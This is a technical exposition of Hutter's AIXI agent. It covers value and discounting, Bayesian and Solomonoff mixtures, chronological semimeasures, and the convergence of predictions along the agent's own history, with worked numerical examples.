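# AIXI and chronological semimeasures: how the universal Bayesian agent is defined and when it is guaranteed to learn

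## The interaction loop, value and universal prediction

AIXI is a mathematical definition of a general-purpose learning agent. The agent initially knows only that some computer program could produce its environment, and it acts to collect as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter, then a researcher at the Swiss artificial intelligence institute IDSIA, introduced AIXI in 2000. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best action when the agent knows the probabilities that govern its environment, as a backgammon player does. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, gives a way to predict data when the probabilities are unknown, provided that the predictor cannot influence the data. AIXI uses a version of Solomonoff's predictor in place of the true probabilities that decision theory requires.

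No computer can run AIXI, because its predictor is incomputable. AIXI is a precise proposal for how to define acting well in an unknown world. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an unlucky choice of initial beliefs can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Hutter, who invented AIXI, had written in 2000 that he expected it to be universally optimal.

### Actions, percepts and policies

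An agent and an environment interact in cycles. In cycle t, the agent performs an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a numerical reward r_t. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor commands and network messages, the observations are camera and sensor readings, and a human supervisor might supply the reward. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 and so on. Leike assumes finitely many possible actions and percepts, and rewards between 0 and 1.

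A policy π is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after any history. An environment ν is a rule that gives the next percept, or a probability for each percept, after any history and the latest action. The true environment is μ. A chess program that always answers the same moves with the same reply is a deterministic environment, and a game with dice is a probabilistic one.

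*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models a deterministic environment as a Turing machine that reads the agent's actions from one tape and writes percepts on another. A probability distribution over such machines gives a probabilistic environment. Hutter allows the probabilities to mean either that the world is random or that it is deterministic and the agent does not know which machine it faces.

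The probability that an environment answers the actions a_1, …, a_t with the percepts e_1, …, e_t is a product with one factor for each cycle:

ν(e_1:t || a_1:t) = ν(e_1 | a_1) · ν(e_2 | a_1 e_1 a_2) · … · ν(e_t | a_1 e_1 … a_t)

The double bar marks the actions as inputs. The expression assigns no probability to the actions, so it is not an ordinary conditional probability, and Leike corrects the older terminology on this point. Each factor contains only actions up to its own cycle, so no percept depends on a later action. Semimeasures with this property are called chronological, and Hutter defined AIXI over them.

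In an example environment ν_1, a machine has two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the right button does so with probability 0.7; otherwise the reward is 0. An agent that presses left and then right receives a 1 followed by a 0 with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the agent chooses each button by tossing a fair coin, the probability of the whole history, including the actions, is 0.24 × ¼ = 0.06, where 0.24 comes from the environment and ¼ from the policy.

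The button machine has no memory. Most research on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, allows the environment a limited memory and works with Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the next percept depends only on the current state and action. The agent can observe the state, so it doesn't need to remember how it got there. Theorems about MDPs often also assume ergodicity, roughly the condition that no part of the environment becomes permanently unreachable. The general setting drops both assumptions. The next percept may depend on anything in the history, so the state has to be the entire history. Hutter points out that every state then occurs at most once in the agent's life. An algorithm that needs to revisit the same state many times therefore can't learn in this setting.

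### Value and the effective horizon

The agent should take into account more than its next reward. In Hutter's chess example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for winning and nothing for earlier moves, so an agent that maximised only the next reward would play terribly.

Suppose first that the agent lives for exactly m cycles. The value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h is the expected sum of the rewards still to come, up to r_m, when π supplies the actions and ν the percepts. An agent that knows ν can find the best policy by working backwards from the last cycle:

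V_opt(h) = max over a of Σ_e ν(e | h a) · [ r + V_opt(h a e) ]

Here r is the reward contained in e, and V_opt is zero after cycle m. The agent averages over percepts, which it does not control, and maximises over its own actions. This planning may take an enormous amount of computation, but it involves no learning.

Usually nobody knows the lifetime m in advance, and letting m go to infinity doesn't solve the problem. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) shows this with an agent that may claim a single prize at a time of its choosing. The prize is worth (t−1)/t in cycle t, so an agent with lifetime m should wait until cycle m. An agent with no last cycle always gains by waiting once more, so it waits forever and gets nothing. Planning over a sliding window fails on the same example. An agent that always looks two cycles ahead prefers claiming the prize in the next cycle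 to claiming it now, and because it has the same preference in every cycle, it never claims the prize.

Hutter's solution is to give every cycle a fixed weight γ_t, with the weights adding up to a finite total. Let Γ_t be the weight that remains from cycle t onwards, Γ_t = γ_t + γ_(t+1) + … . The discounted value after a history h that ends just before cycle t is

V^π_ν(h) = (1/Γ_t) · E[ γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + … | h ]

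where E is the expectation under π and ν. Division by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every age. In ν_1, the policy "always press left" has value 0.8 in cycle 1 and still has value 0.8 in cycle 1,000, whatever the weights are. And because the weight belongs to the cycle itself and not to the delay, the agent does not change its mind as time passes. With the weights γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), the prize is worth 1/12 in cycle 2, 1/18 in cycle 3 and less after that. The agent plans to claim it in cycle 2, and when cycle 2 arrives it does.

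Discounting limits how far ahead the agent effectively plans. The effective horizon H_t(ε) is the smallest number of cycles h for which Γ_(t+h) ≤ ε · Γ_t. *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on a software demonstration of such agents, describes it as the distance the agent can plan ahead while still counting a proportion 1 − ε of the available return. Since no reward exceeds 1, rewards beyond the horizon can change the value by at most ε.

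The usual choice is geometric discounting, γ_t = γ^t for a constant γ below 1. Then Γ_(t+h)/Γ_t = γ^h, which does not depend on t, so the horizon is the same at every age. With γ = 0.95, half of the remaining weight always lies within the next 14 cycles and nine tenths within the next 45. For any such horizon, there is a task that needs a longer one. Hutter remarks that five moves of foresight are enough for tic-tac-toe but definitely not for chess.

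The weights 1/(t(t+1)) instead give the agent a horizon that grows with its age. Each weight equals 1/t − 1/(t+1), so the sum from cycle t onward telescopes to Γ_t = 1/t, and Γ_(t+h)/Γ_t = t/(t+h). This ratio falls to one half at h = t and to one tenth at h = 9t. An agent in cycle 10 gives half its weight to the next 10 cycles, and in cycle 1,000 it gives half to the next 1,000. Hutter finds this choice appealing because nobody has to fix a time scale beforehand, and because people of a given age rarely plan for more years than they have already lived.

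### Mixtures and posterior weights

So far the agent has known ν. A Bayesian agent that does not know the true environment starts from a class of candidates and gives each candidate ν a positive prior weight w(ν), with weights that sum to 1. It then acts as though the weighted sum were its environment:

ξ(e_1:t || a_1:t) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e_1:t || a_1:t)

This sum is the mixture ξ. After a history, the posterior weight of a candidate is its share of the sum, w(ν) · ν(e_1:t || a_1:t) / ξ(e_1:t || a_1:t). Candidates that gave high probability to what happened gain weight relative to the others.

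We can add a second candidate, ν_2, to the button machine example. Under ν_2, the left button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, instead of 0.8 as under ν_1. The right button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 under both. Each candidate starts with weight ½. The agent presses left three times and receives 1, 1 and 0. This has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under ν_1 and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 under ν_2. The posterior weights are therefore 0.128/0.224 = 4/7 and 0.096/0.224 = 3/7, and the mixture's probability that the left button gives a reward next time rises from 0.6 to about 0.63. Three presses are weak evidence, but after 100 presses with 80 rewards, the odds in favour of ν_1 exceed 10^14 to one.

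The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the candidates, weighted by the posterior. The best achievable value in the mixture is at most the same weighted average of the best achievable values in the candidates, as Leike proves for mixtures in general. An agent that knew which candidate was true would press left in ν_1 and right in ν_2, for values of 0.8 and 0.7, which average to 0.75 at the start. The Bayesian agent does not know which is true, so 0.75 is only an upper bound for it. It can be sure of 0.7 by always pressing right, but to get closer to 0.75 it must press left for some cycles to find out what reward that button gives.

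All the terms of the mixture are nonnegative, so ξ ≥ w(ν) · ν for every candidate ν, on sequences of any length. This property is called dominance. Because w(ν) is fixed, the mixture always assigns a sequence at least that fraction of the probability ν assigns it, however long the sequence grows. Nearly every positive result about learning in this field starts from this inequality.

### Solomonoff's predictor

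A mixture can only be as good as its list of candidates, and Solomonoff's list contains every candidate that a computer could work with. The simplest setting has no actions. A source emits a string of symbols, such as zeros and ones, and the task is to predict the next one.

The weights come from Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts on a fixed universal Turing machine, which is a machine that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program prints it, while a typical record of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. For a probability distribution ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν. No program computes K exactly, and changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant, though the constant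 can be large.

Solomonoff defined M(x) as the probability that the universal machine prints a string beginning with x when its input is a sequence of fair coin tosses. The input begins with a given program of length ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ, so M(x) is the sum of 2^−ℓ over all minimal programs whose output begins with x. Short programs dominate the sum, in keeping with Ockham's razor, but every program that fits the data contributes. The predicted probability of a symbol b after x is M(xb)/M(x).

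These predictions do not quite add up to 1. Suppose that only three programs print a string beginning with x. Two have length 2, and one of them prints a 0 after x while the other prints a 1. The third has length 3 and prints nothing after x, either because it halts or because it runs forever without further output. Then M(x) = ¼ + ¼ + ⅛ = ⅝, while M(x0) + M(x1) = ½. The difference of ⅛ is missing mass, which the third program contributes to M(x) but to neither continuation. M is a semimeasure, a function that assigns at most 1 to the empty string and whose values at x0 and x1 sum to at most its value at x, for every string x. A probability measure is the special case in which both conditions hold with equality.

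No general procedure can identify the silent programs so that they can be excluded; a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print something. But we can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−ℓ each time we find another program of length ℓ that prints x. The total rises towards M(x), though we never know how far it still has to go. Functions that can be approximated from below in this way are called lower semicomputable. Hutter notes that M can be rescaled to add up to 1, but the result is no longer lower semicomputable.

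M also dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, including every computable probability distribution, meaning that M(x) is at least 2^−K(ν) · ν(x), up to a constant factor that does not depend on x. Leike cites a 2011 proof by Wood and colleagues that M can equivalently be defined as a Bayesian mixture over all these semimeasures, with weights proportional to 2^−K(ν).

How good are the predictions? Hutter gives a short proof for the case in which the source follows a fixed computable sequence, such as the binary digits of π. Let p_t be the probability that M gives to the correct symbol at step t. For any number p between 0 and 1, (1 − p)² is at most −½ ln p. Add this up over all steps, and the right-hand side becomes −½ times the logarithm of the product p_1 p_2 p_3 … . That product is at least 2^−K, where K is now the length of the shortest program that prints the whole sequence,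 because this program alone contributes 2^−K to M. So

Σ_t (1 − p_t)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K

If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the squared errors sum to at most 347 over the whole infinite sequence. When there are only two symbols, a wrong guess means that p_t was at most ½, which adds at least ¼ to the sum, so there are fewer than about 1,400 wrong guesses. Leike states this bound as roughly 1.4 errors per bit of the program.

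Solomonoff proved the corresponding statement for random sources in 1978. If the symbols come from a computable distribution μ, the expected sum, over all steps, of the squared difference between M's probability for a 0 and the true one is at most (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) plus a constant. (Hutter's 2000 paper has ln 2 · K(μ) because it counts the error on both symbols.) The proof again uses dominance, which bounds the expected logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) by K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, for strings of any length. This expected logarithm is a sum of contributions from each step, and by Pinsker's inequality the expected squared error at a step is at most half of that step's contribution. Since the expected total is finite, the errors converge to zero with probability one.

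The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so a predictor may do well for a long time and then make mistakes. Leike adds that even on a computable sequence, M's confidence in the right symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function would. The constant in the bound depends on the choice of universal machine, so no guarantee for a given number of steps holds for all machines. Still, the theorem requires only that the source be computable. The source need not repeat itself, settle down, or allow recovery from mistakes.

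### Data that depend on the agent

In this setting, the predictor's forecasts do not affect the data it receives. Hutter calls such environments passive. A weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and gets rain loses something, perhaps a reward, but he sees the same rain he would have seen after a correct forecast. Two forecasters with opposite opinions therefore receive the same data, which can bring their opinions closer together over time.

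The environment μ and the policy π together generate an agent's history. Changing the policy changes the percepts, and the history doesn't show what other actions would have led to. An agent with a long enough horizon has a reason to try some of those actions, since what it learns may later earn it many times the reward it gives up by exploring, but the error bound does not guarantee that it will try enough of them.

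The button machine is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose ν_1 is the true environment, so that left gives a reward with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.7. The agent starts with weight ½ on each candidate and looks only one cycle ahead. Under the mixture, left gives a reward with probability only 0.6, so the agent presses right. Both candidates agree about the right button, so every percept multiplies both likelihoods by the same factor. The weights therefore stay at ½, and the agent presses right forever, even though the mixture assigns every percept it receives the same probability as the true environment does.

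## Hutter's definition of AIXI over chronological semimeasures (2000)

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which Hutter wrote in April 2000, builds AIXI in two steps. It first defines AIμ, an agent that knows the true environment μ and only has to plan. It then replaces μ with a universal mixture ξ. The first step is ordinary sequential decision theory in a notation that suits the second, and Hutter himself says it contains nothing new.

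### AIμ, the agent that knows its environment

Hutter first models the agent and environment as two deterministic programs, p and q, which exchange actions and percepts over two shared tapes. Each program also has a private work tape. Neither can read a symbol before the other has written it, and Hutter calls machines that interact in this order chronological. If the agent knows q and runs for a finite number m of cycles, it can compare every possible way to behave and pick the one with the highest total reward.

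Now let μ be a probability distribution over programs q. After some history, the agent discards every program that would have answered its past actions with different percepts. It then looks for the policy with the highest average reward over the remaining programs, weighted by μ(q). Hutter calls this the functional form of AIμ. We can also describe μ by the probabilities of percepts: μ(e_1:n || a_1:n) is the total weight of the programs that answer the actions a_1:n with the percepts e_1:n. In these terms, the action of AIμ in cycle t is

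a_t = argmax over a_t of Σ_{e_t} max_{a_(t+1)} Σ_{e_(t+1)} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · μ(e_1:m || a_1:m)

where "argmax" means the action that attains the maximum, and the history fixes all actions and percepts before cycle t. This is the expectimax formula, so called because it alternates expectations over percepts with maxima over actions. For a probability measure μ, it is the backward recursion for V_opt written out in full.

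The maxima and sums must appear in chronological order. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land on heads or tails in cycle 1 and earns a reward of 1 in cycle 2 if it names the side it saw. The maximum over a_2 is to the right of the sum over e_1, so the agent can choose a different second action after each observation, and the value is ½ + ½ = 1. If both maxima came first, the agent would have to choose its second action before seeing the coin, and the value would be only ½. Placing a sum too early causes the opposite error, because it lets the agent use an observation it has not yet made. If the agent has to name the side in cycle 1, before the coin lands, the correct value is ½, but a formula with the sum over e_1 to the left of the maximum over a_1 would give 1.

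Hutter proves that the functional form and the expectimax formula choose the same actions. He writes out the case with two cycles left and says that the general case differs only in its messier notation. The functional form takes a maximum over whole policies, and a policy for the last cycle is a function from what the agent has seen to what it does. In the first coin game there are four such functions: always say heads, always say tails, name the side seen, and name the other side. The best is to name the side seen, which gives the same total as choosing the best action separately after heads and after tails. The maximum over functions outside the sum can therefore be replaced by a maximum over single actions inside it.

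No policy has a higher expected reward in μ than AIμ. If μ is computable and there are finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, a program can calculate what AIμ does, but the calculation would take too long to be practical. Hutter had in mind an agent that sends and receives something like video images, with about 2^16 bits for an action and a percept together, and that runs for up to 2^32 (about four billion) cycles. One cycle then has 2^65536 possible combinations of action and percept. The agent can try only a tiny fraction of them in that time, but the formula goes through all of them again for each remaining cycle.

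### Replacing μ with ξ

To get AIXI, Hutter gives each environment program q the weight 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The percept probabilities become

ξ(e_1:n || a_1:n) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q), over all chronological programs q that answer a_1:n with e_1:n

and the agent acts by the same formula as before:

a_t = argmax over a_t of Σ_{e_t} max_{a_(t+1)} Σ_{e_(t+1)} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1:m || a_1:m)

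Hutter wrote the name as AIξ and asked readers in a footnote to pronounce it "aixi" and spell it AIXI when they have no Greek letters.

A toy example with three environment programs illustrates the formula. The agent has two buttons and looks one cycle ahead. Program A is 2 bits long, so it has weight ¼, and it always rewards the left button. Programs B and C are 3 bits long, so each has weight ⅛. B always rewards the right button, while C rewards left in cycle 1 and right in every later cycle. In cycle 1, the agent presses left, because A and C reward left, with a total weight of ⅜, and only B rewards right. A reward arrives, which rules out B. In cycle 2, left has weight ¼ and right has ⅛, so the agent presses left again. If no reward comes this time, only C is consistent with the history, and the agent presses right from then on.

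The agent in this example changes its behaviour without a separate learning procedure. It applies the same formula to a longer history, and fewer programs remain in the sum. Hutter likewise says that AIXI does not try to learn μ directly.

The definition does not specify the universal machine that runs the programs, the sets of actions and percepts, or the horizon m. Hutter expected the first two to matter little. The universal machine turned out to matter more than he expected, because it fixes the agent's initial beliefs, and Leike's result on unlucky initial beliefs concerns that choice. Hutter acknowledged only the horizon as a "significant arbitrariness". In the shorter paper of December 2000, he suggests that any very large and simple number might do, such as 2 to the power 2^16, but says he does not know whether the choice is a side issue or will become a central topic.

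### The condition on percept probabilities

Like Solomonoff's M, ξ is not a probability measure, because some programs stop producing output. Unlike in passive prediction, whether a program stops can depend on the agent's actions.

For a true probability measure over percepts, the probabilities of all possible continuations add up exactly:

Σ_{e_n} μ(e_1:n || a_1:n) = μ(e_1:n−1 || a_1:n−1)

The action a_n appears on the left and not on the right, so the sum on the left must be the same for every a_n. An action in cycle n therefore cannot change the probability of what the agent perceived in earlier cycles. For ξ, Hutter can claim only an inequality. A function ν is a chronological semimeasure if it assigns at most 1 to the empty history and if

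Σ_{e_n} ν(e_1:n || a_1:n) ≤ ν(e_1:n−1 || a_1:n−1), for every action a_n

after every history. The left side may now vary with a_n, but it never exceeds a bound in which a_n does not occur. It is easy to see that ξ meets the condition. Any program that answers a_1:n with e_1:n−1 and some further percept must already have answered a_1:n−1 with e_1:n−1. Programs can drop out of the sum in cycle n, and none can join it.

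Here is a small example with one cycle, two actions and two percepts:

| | percept 0 | percept 1 | sum | missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| action 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| action 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |

Both sums are at most 1, so this is a chronological semimeasure, although the missing mass depends on the action. We can build it from programs. Programs with total weight 0.5 always answer 0, and others with total weight 0.3 always answer 1. The remaining programs, with total weight 0.2, loop forever when they read action 0. When they read action 1, half of them by weight answer 0 and the other half answer 1.

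The missing probability mass can change which action the agent chooses. Suppose that percept 0 carries a reward of 1 and percept 1 carries none. Under the expectimax formula, action 1 has an expected reward of 0.6 and action 0 has 0.5, so the agent chooses action 1. If we rescaled the probabilities for action 0 to sum to 1, percept 0 would have probability 0.625 and the agent would choose action 0. AIXI does not rescale, so it in effect assigns zero reward to the case where the environment stops producing percepts, which later authors interpret as the agent's death.

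Missing mass can also make the different forms of the agent choose different actions. Hutter overlooked this in 2000 when he extended their equivalence to all chronological semimeasures. Suppose the agent lives for two cycles and first chooses between two buttons. The first button gives a reward of 1, after which the environment produces no more percepts. The second gives ½, and the environment continues without further rewards. The backward recursion values the first button at 1 and the second at ½, so the agent chooses the first. The expectimax formula instead multiplies the whole sum r_1 + r_2 by the probability of both percepts. Since no second percept has any probability after the first button, the formula values that button at 0 and the agent chooses the second.

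Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, treat the two versions separately and find that they also differ in computability. They consider whether there is a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has done so. For an agent with infinitely many discounted cycles, such a program exists for a nearly optimal version of AIXI if the recursion defines the values. If the expectimax version defines them, they prove that for some universal machines no such program exists, even for near-optimality. They use near-optimality because it is hard to tell whether two actions have exactly the same value.

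### Why percepts must not depend on later actions

Leike and Hutter also word the chronological condition differently. They start with a function that takes an infinite sequence of actions and returns a semimeasure over percepts. The function is chronological if any two action sequences that agree up to cycle t give the same probability to the percepts up to cycle t. We can therefore drop the later actions and write ν(e_1:t || a_1:t), and the semimeasure property becomes Hutter's inequality. Hutter's notation from 2000 left this independence implicit, since his ν doesn't take the later actions as arguments.

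The condition excludes an environment in which the first percept equals the second action. Let actions and percepts be 0 or 1, let e_2 always be 0, and let

ν(e_1 e_2 || a_1 a_2) = 1 if e_1 = a_2 and e_2 = 0, and 0 otherwise

For any fixed pair of actions, this is a valid probability distribution over percepts, so checking one action sequence at a time doesn't reveal the problem. It violates the later wording because the action sequences 00 and 01 agree in cycle 1 but give the first percept 0 probabilities of 1 and 0, respectively. It also violates Hutter's inequality, which requires ν(0 || a_1) to be at least 1 when a_2 is 0, and ν(1 || a_1) to be at least 1 when a_2 is 1, so the two possible first percepts would have a total probability of at least 2.

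With this ν, the expectimax formula no longer computes an expectation. Suppose the agent receives no reward in cycle 1 and a reward of 1 in cycle 2, whatever it does. The formula adds up two branches. In the branch with e_1 = 0, the agent chooses a_2 = 0, which gives that branch probability 1. In the branch with e_1 = 1, it chooses a_2 = 1, which also gives that branch probability 1. The formula therefore gives an expected reward of 2, although the total reward is always 1. For an agent that always does the opposite of what it has just perceived, every history has probability 0. These errors arise because the sum over e_1 requires probabilities that depend on a_2, which the agent has not yet chosen.

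Avoiding this fault takes some care. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention as an unpublished result that an alternative universal mixture in Hutter's 2005 book is not a chronological semimeasure.

With the condition in place, we can define the probability of the next percept as a ratio,

ν(e_n | h a_n) = ν(e_1:n || a_1:n) / ν(e_1:n−1 || a_1:n−1)

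where h is the history before cycle n and the denominator is not zero. The inequality guarantees that each ratio is at most 1 and that the ratios for all possible percepts sum to at most 1. So the agent can plan in the order of time, because each sum over percepts needs only actions that the agent has already chosen at that point in the plan.

The condition also means that AIXI treats its own actions as inputs to the environment, and only the percepts that follow as evidence about it. Choosing or considering the action a_n does not change the posterior weight of any environment, which remains its share of the mixture after n−1 cycles until the percept of cycle n arrives. In a factory where machines with a generous left button mostly go to workers who like to press left, an observer who sees somebody press left has some evidence that the machine is generous. An agent that drew the same conclusion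 from its own decision could treat that as a reason to press left. Wyeth and Hutter point out that ξ is not a semimeasure over whole histories of actions and percepts, because it does not divide probability among the actions. They also study an agent whose beliefs do cover its own actions.

### Two forms of the universal mixture

The sum over programs is one of two definitions of ξ in Hutter's paper. The other is a Bayesian mixture in the form used for the button machine, with a far longer list of candidates:

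ξ(e_1:n || a_1:n) = Σ_ν 2^−K(ν) · ν(e_1:n || a_1:n), over all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures ν

The first definition contains only deterministic programs, while the second also contains random environments. Hutter claims that they nevertheless agree up to a constant factor, which depends on the universal machine but not on the history.

No single deterministic program behaves like an environment in which a fair coin decides every percept, whatever the agent does. Let T be a program of c bits that, for each action it reads, copies the next bit after it on its tape to the output. Any percept sequence of length n is then produced by the program consisting of T followed by those n bits. This program has weight 2^−(c+n), which is 2^−c times the sequence's probability under the coin, 2^−n. Together, the deterministic programs therefore give every percept sequence at least 2^−c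 times the probability it has under the coin.

Hutter's general argument has the same shape. He states that for each ν in the second sum there is a machine T that turns random bits into percepts with exactly the probabilities of ν, and that the length of T is K(ν) up to a constant. If we keep only the programs that begin with T, the first sum is at least

ξ(e_1:n || a_1:n) ≥ c · 2^−K(ν) · ν(e_1:n || a_1:n)

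for some constant c > 0 that depends only on the universal machine. This is the dominance inequality, now for environments with actions. The second definition satisfies it for the same reason as any other mixture. And because each version of ξ is itself a lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure, each dominates the other, so their ratio always lies between two positive constants.

The weak point is the existence of T, whose construction Hutter says "will not be done here." *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) supplies the references. A textbook by Li and Vitányi proves that the program sum equals a mixture up to a constant factor, and Wood, Sunehag and Hutter prove an exact identity. *Principles* concludes that an agent whose prior covers only deterministic computable environments acts exactly like one whose prior covers a much larger set that includes stochastic environments.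 For sequences without actions, *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) also reports the converse, that every universal mixture is the output distribution of some universal machine. Wyeth and Hutter give both the program sum and the mixture for environments and again equate them up to a constant factor. They also allow other weights, such as 1/(i(i+1)) for the i-th environment on the list.

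A constant factor between two universal mixtures adds only a constant to a bound on total prediction errors, but it can change which action an agent chooses. For example, one mixture may give a reward probability of 0.6 to the left button and 0.5 to the right. A second mixture that always stays within a factor of 2 of the first may give 0.4 to the left and 0.5 to the right, so the two agents press different buttons. The name AIXI therefore covers a family of agents, one for each choice of universal machine or weights.

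The dominance inequality holds for every action sequence, including those that AIXI never chooses. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" because fixing any sequence of them reduces the proof to the argument about strings without actions. Programs also become slightly simpler to handle. In Solomonoff's setting a program may print more than the string x, whereas an environment program can count the actions it has read and print exactly that many percepts. Hutter then derives from dominance that ξ's predictions converge to those of μ along the history that actually occurs.

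### Listing the environments

The mixture form also has a gap. The argument that the two forms dominate each other requires the mixture to belong to the class it sums over, so we must be able to approximate the mixture from below. We can approximate the weights 2^−K(ν) from below, because a longer search can only find shorter programs, which raise the weight. But we also need a program that lists all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures, and no program can decide whether an arbitrary function is one.

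Hutter's way out is to list all functions that can be approximated from below, whether or not they meet the condition, and to trim each one until it does. Let φ(s, i) be the approximation at stage i to the function's value for history s, so that φ rises with i. The trimmed function starts from the empty history, where it accepts only values of at most 1, and works towards longer histories. For a history of length n it looks at the values at stage i for all possible last percepts together. It accepts them only if their sum is at most the value that it has already accepted for the first n−1 cycles. At any time it uses the latest stage that passes this test. (If there are infinitely many possible percepts, it considers only finitely many of them at each stage, so that it can compute the sum.)

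For example, let the accepted value for the empty history be 1, and let some function approximate the probabilities of two percepts after action 0 as follows:

| stage | percept 0 | percept 1 | sum | passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | yes |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | no |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | no |

The trimmed function stays at 0.5 and 0.4 forever, so a mass of 0.1 is missing. Further down the tree, the bound may rise as the computation goes on, so a stage that failed the test earlier can pass it later. The accepted values never fall, so the trimmed function is still lower semicomputable. It also satisfies the chronological inequality by construction.

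Trimming must also preserve any function ρ that is already a chronological semimeasure. Hutter first multiplies ρ's approximation at stage i by 1 − 1/i, so that the values keep rising towards ρ without reaching it. At any given stage, the sum over the last percept is then strictly below ρ's value for the shorter history. The accepted value for the shorter history rises towards ρ's value, so it eventually exceeds that sum, and from then on the stage passes the test. Since every stage eventually passes, the trimmed function converges to ρ. The resulting list contains all and only the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures, many of them more than once. Levin had already shown that such a list exists for strings without actions.

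The same method cannot be used to list proper probability measures, which have no missing mass, because trimming can stop a sum from rising above its bound but cannot make it reach the bound. In the table, the missing 0.1 would have to be assigned somewhere. While the computation runs, we cannot tell whether a gap is permanent or whether the next stage will fill it, and in an approximation from below we cannot take back any probability that we assign too early.

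No cleverer method would work either. Hutter (2005) notes in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that if we can approximate a probability measure from below, we can also approximate it from above, because the probability of one string is 1 minus the probabilities of all other strings of the same length. We can therefore compute such a measure to any desired precision. If a program could list all of these measures, we could mix them with computable weights, and the mixture would be a computable measure that dominates every measure on the list.

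Such a mixture cannot exist. For any computable measure ρ over strings of zeros and ones, we can build a sequence by always choosing the symbol that ρ considers less likely. This rule is computable, so the measure that gives the sequence probability 1 belongs on the list. But ρ gives the first n symbols a probability of at most 2^−n, so the ratio between the two probabilities eventually exceeds any constant factor. (When ρ considers the two symbols almost equally likely, a program working with approximations may pick the wrong one. The probability then shrinks slightly more slowly, but it still shrinks toward zero.) The same argument applies to agents, because an environment whose output doesn't depend on the agent's actions is just a source of symbols.

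Extending the class to everything that a program can approximate in the limit, from below or otherwise, would not help, because Hutter also proves that no semimeasure a program can approximate in this way dominates all the measures of that kind. Among the classes he compares, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest for which a program can still approximate a dominating mixture. They include every computable probability measure, so AIXI's list of candidates contains every computable environment, along with others that may stop responding.

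## What AIXI learns on its own path, and what was first claimed (2000)

AIXI can plan well only if the mixture ξ comes to resemble the true environment μ in the ways that affect its plans. Hutter proved in April 2000 that ξ converges to μ along the history the agent produces. He hoped that AIXI's actions would therefore approach those of AIμ, the agent that knows μ. But the theorem covers only the actions the agent takes, as Hutter himself pointed out.

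### Convergence along the agent's history

The proof begins with an inequality about a single cycle. Let y_1, y_2, … be the probabilities that μ gives to the possible percepts after the agent's action, and let z_1, z_2, … be the probabilities that ξ gives to them. The y's must sum to 1, and the z's may sum to less. Then

2 Σ_i y_i (y_i − z_i)² ≤ Σ_i y_i ln(y_i / z_i)

The left side is twice the expected squared error of ξ on the percept that occurs. In the button machine, suppose ν_1 is true and the agent presses left for the first time. The true probability of a reward is 0.8 and the mixture's is 0.6, so the left side is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, and the right side is about 0.092.

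The inequality allows ξ to have missing mass but requires μ to have none. Suppose μ returns percept 0 with probability ½ and otherwise stops, while ξ assigns percept 0 probability 1. The left side is then ¼, which exceeds the right side, ½ ln ½, or about −0.35. So the theorem covers only environments that never stop producing percepts.

Now write μ_k and ξ_k for the probabilities that μ and ξ give to the percept that occurs in cycle k. As in Solomonoff's proof for strings, the logarithms for n cycles add up to a single one:

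Σ_k ln(μ_k / ξ_k) = ln [ μ(e_1:n || a_1:n) / ξ(e_1:n || a_1:n) ]

By dominance, the right side never exceeds K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, however large n is. Together with the inequality for single cycles, this gives

E[ Σ_k (μ_k − ξ_k)² ] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) + constant

where the sum runs over all cycles and the expectation is over the histories that μ and the agent generate. Since the total is finite, the error μ_k − ξ_k goes to zero with probability one. The agent may choose its actions in any way at all, because dominance holds for every action sequence.

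For a mixture over a smaller class, −ln w(μ) replaces K(μ) ln 2. In the button machine, w(ν_1) is ½, so the expected squared errors total at most about 0.35 over the agent's infinite life, and the first press of the left button contributes 0.04. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) extends the bound to true environments outside the class. For any candidate ρ, the bound becomes −ln w(ρ) plus the expected logarithm of μ/ρ over the percepts so far. If this expected logarithm stays finite for some candidate, the mixture's predictions still converge to the truth. If it grows, but more slowly than the number of cycles, they converge only on average over time.

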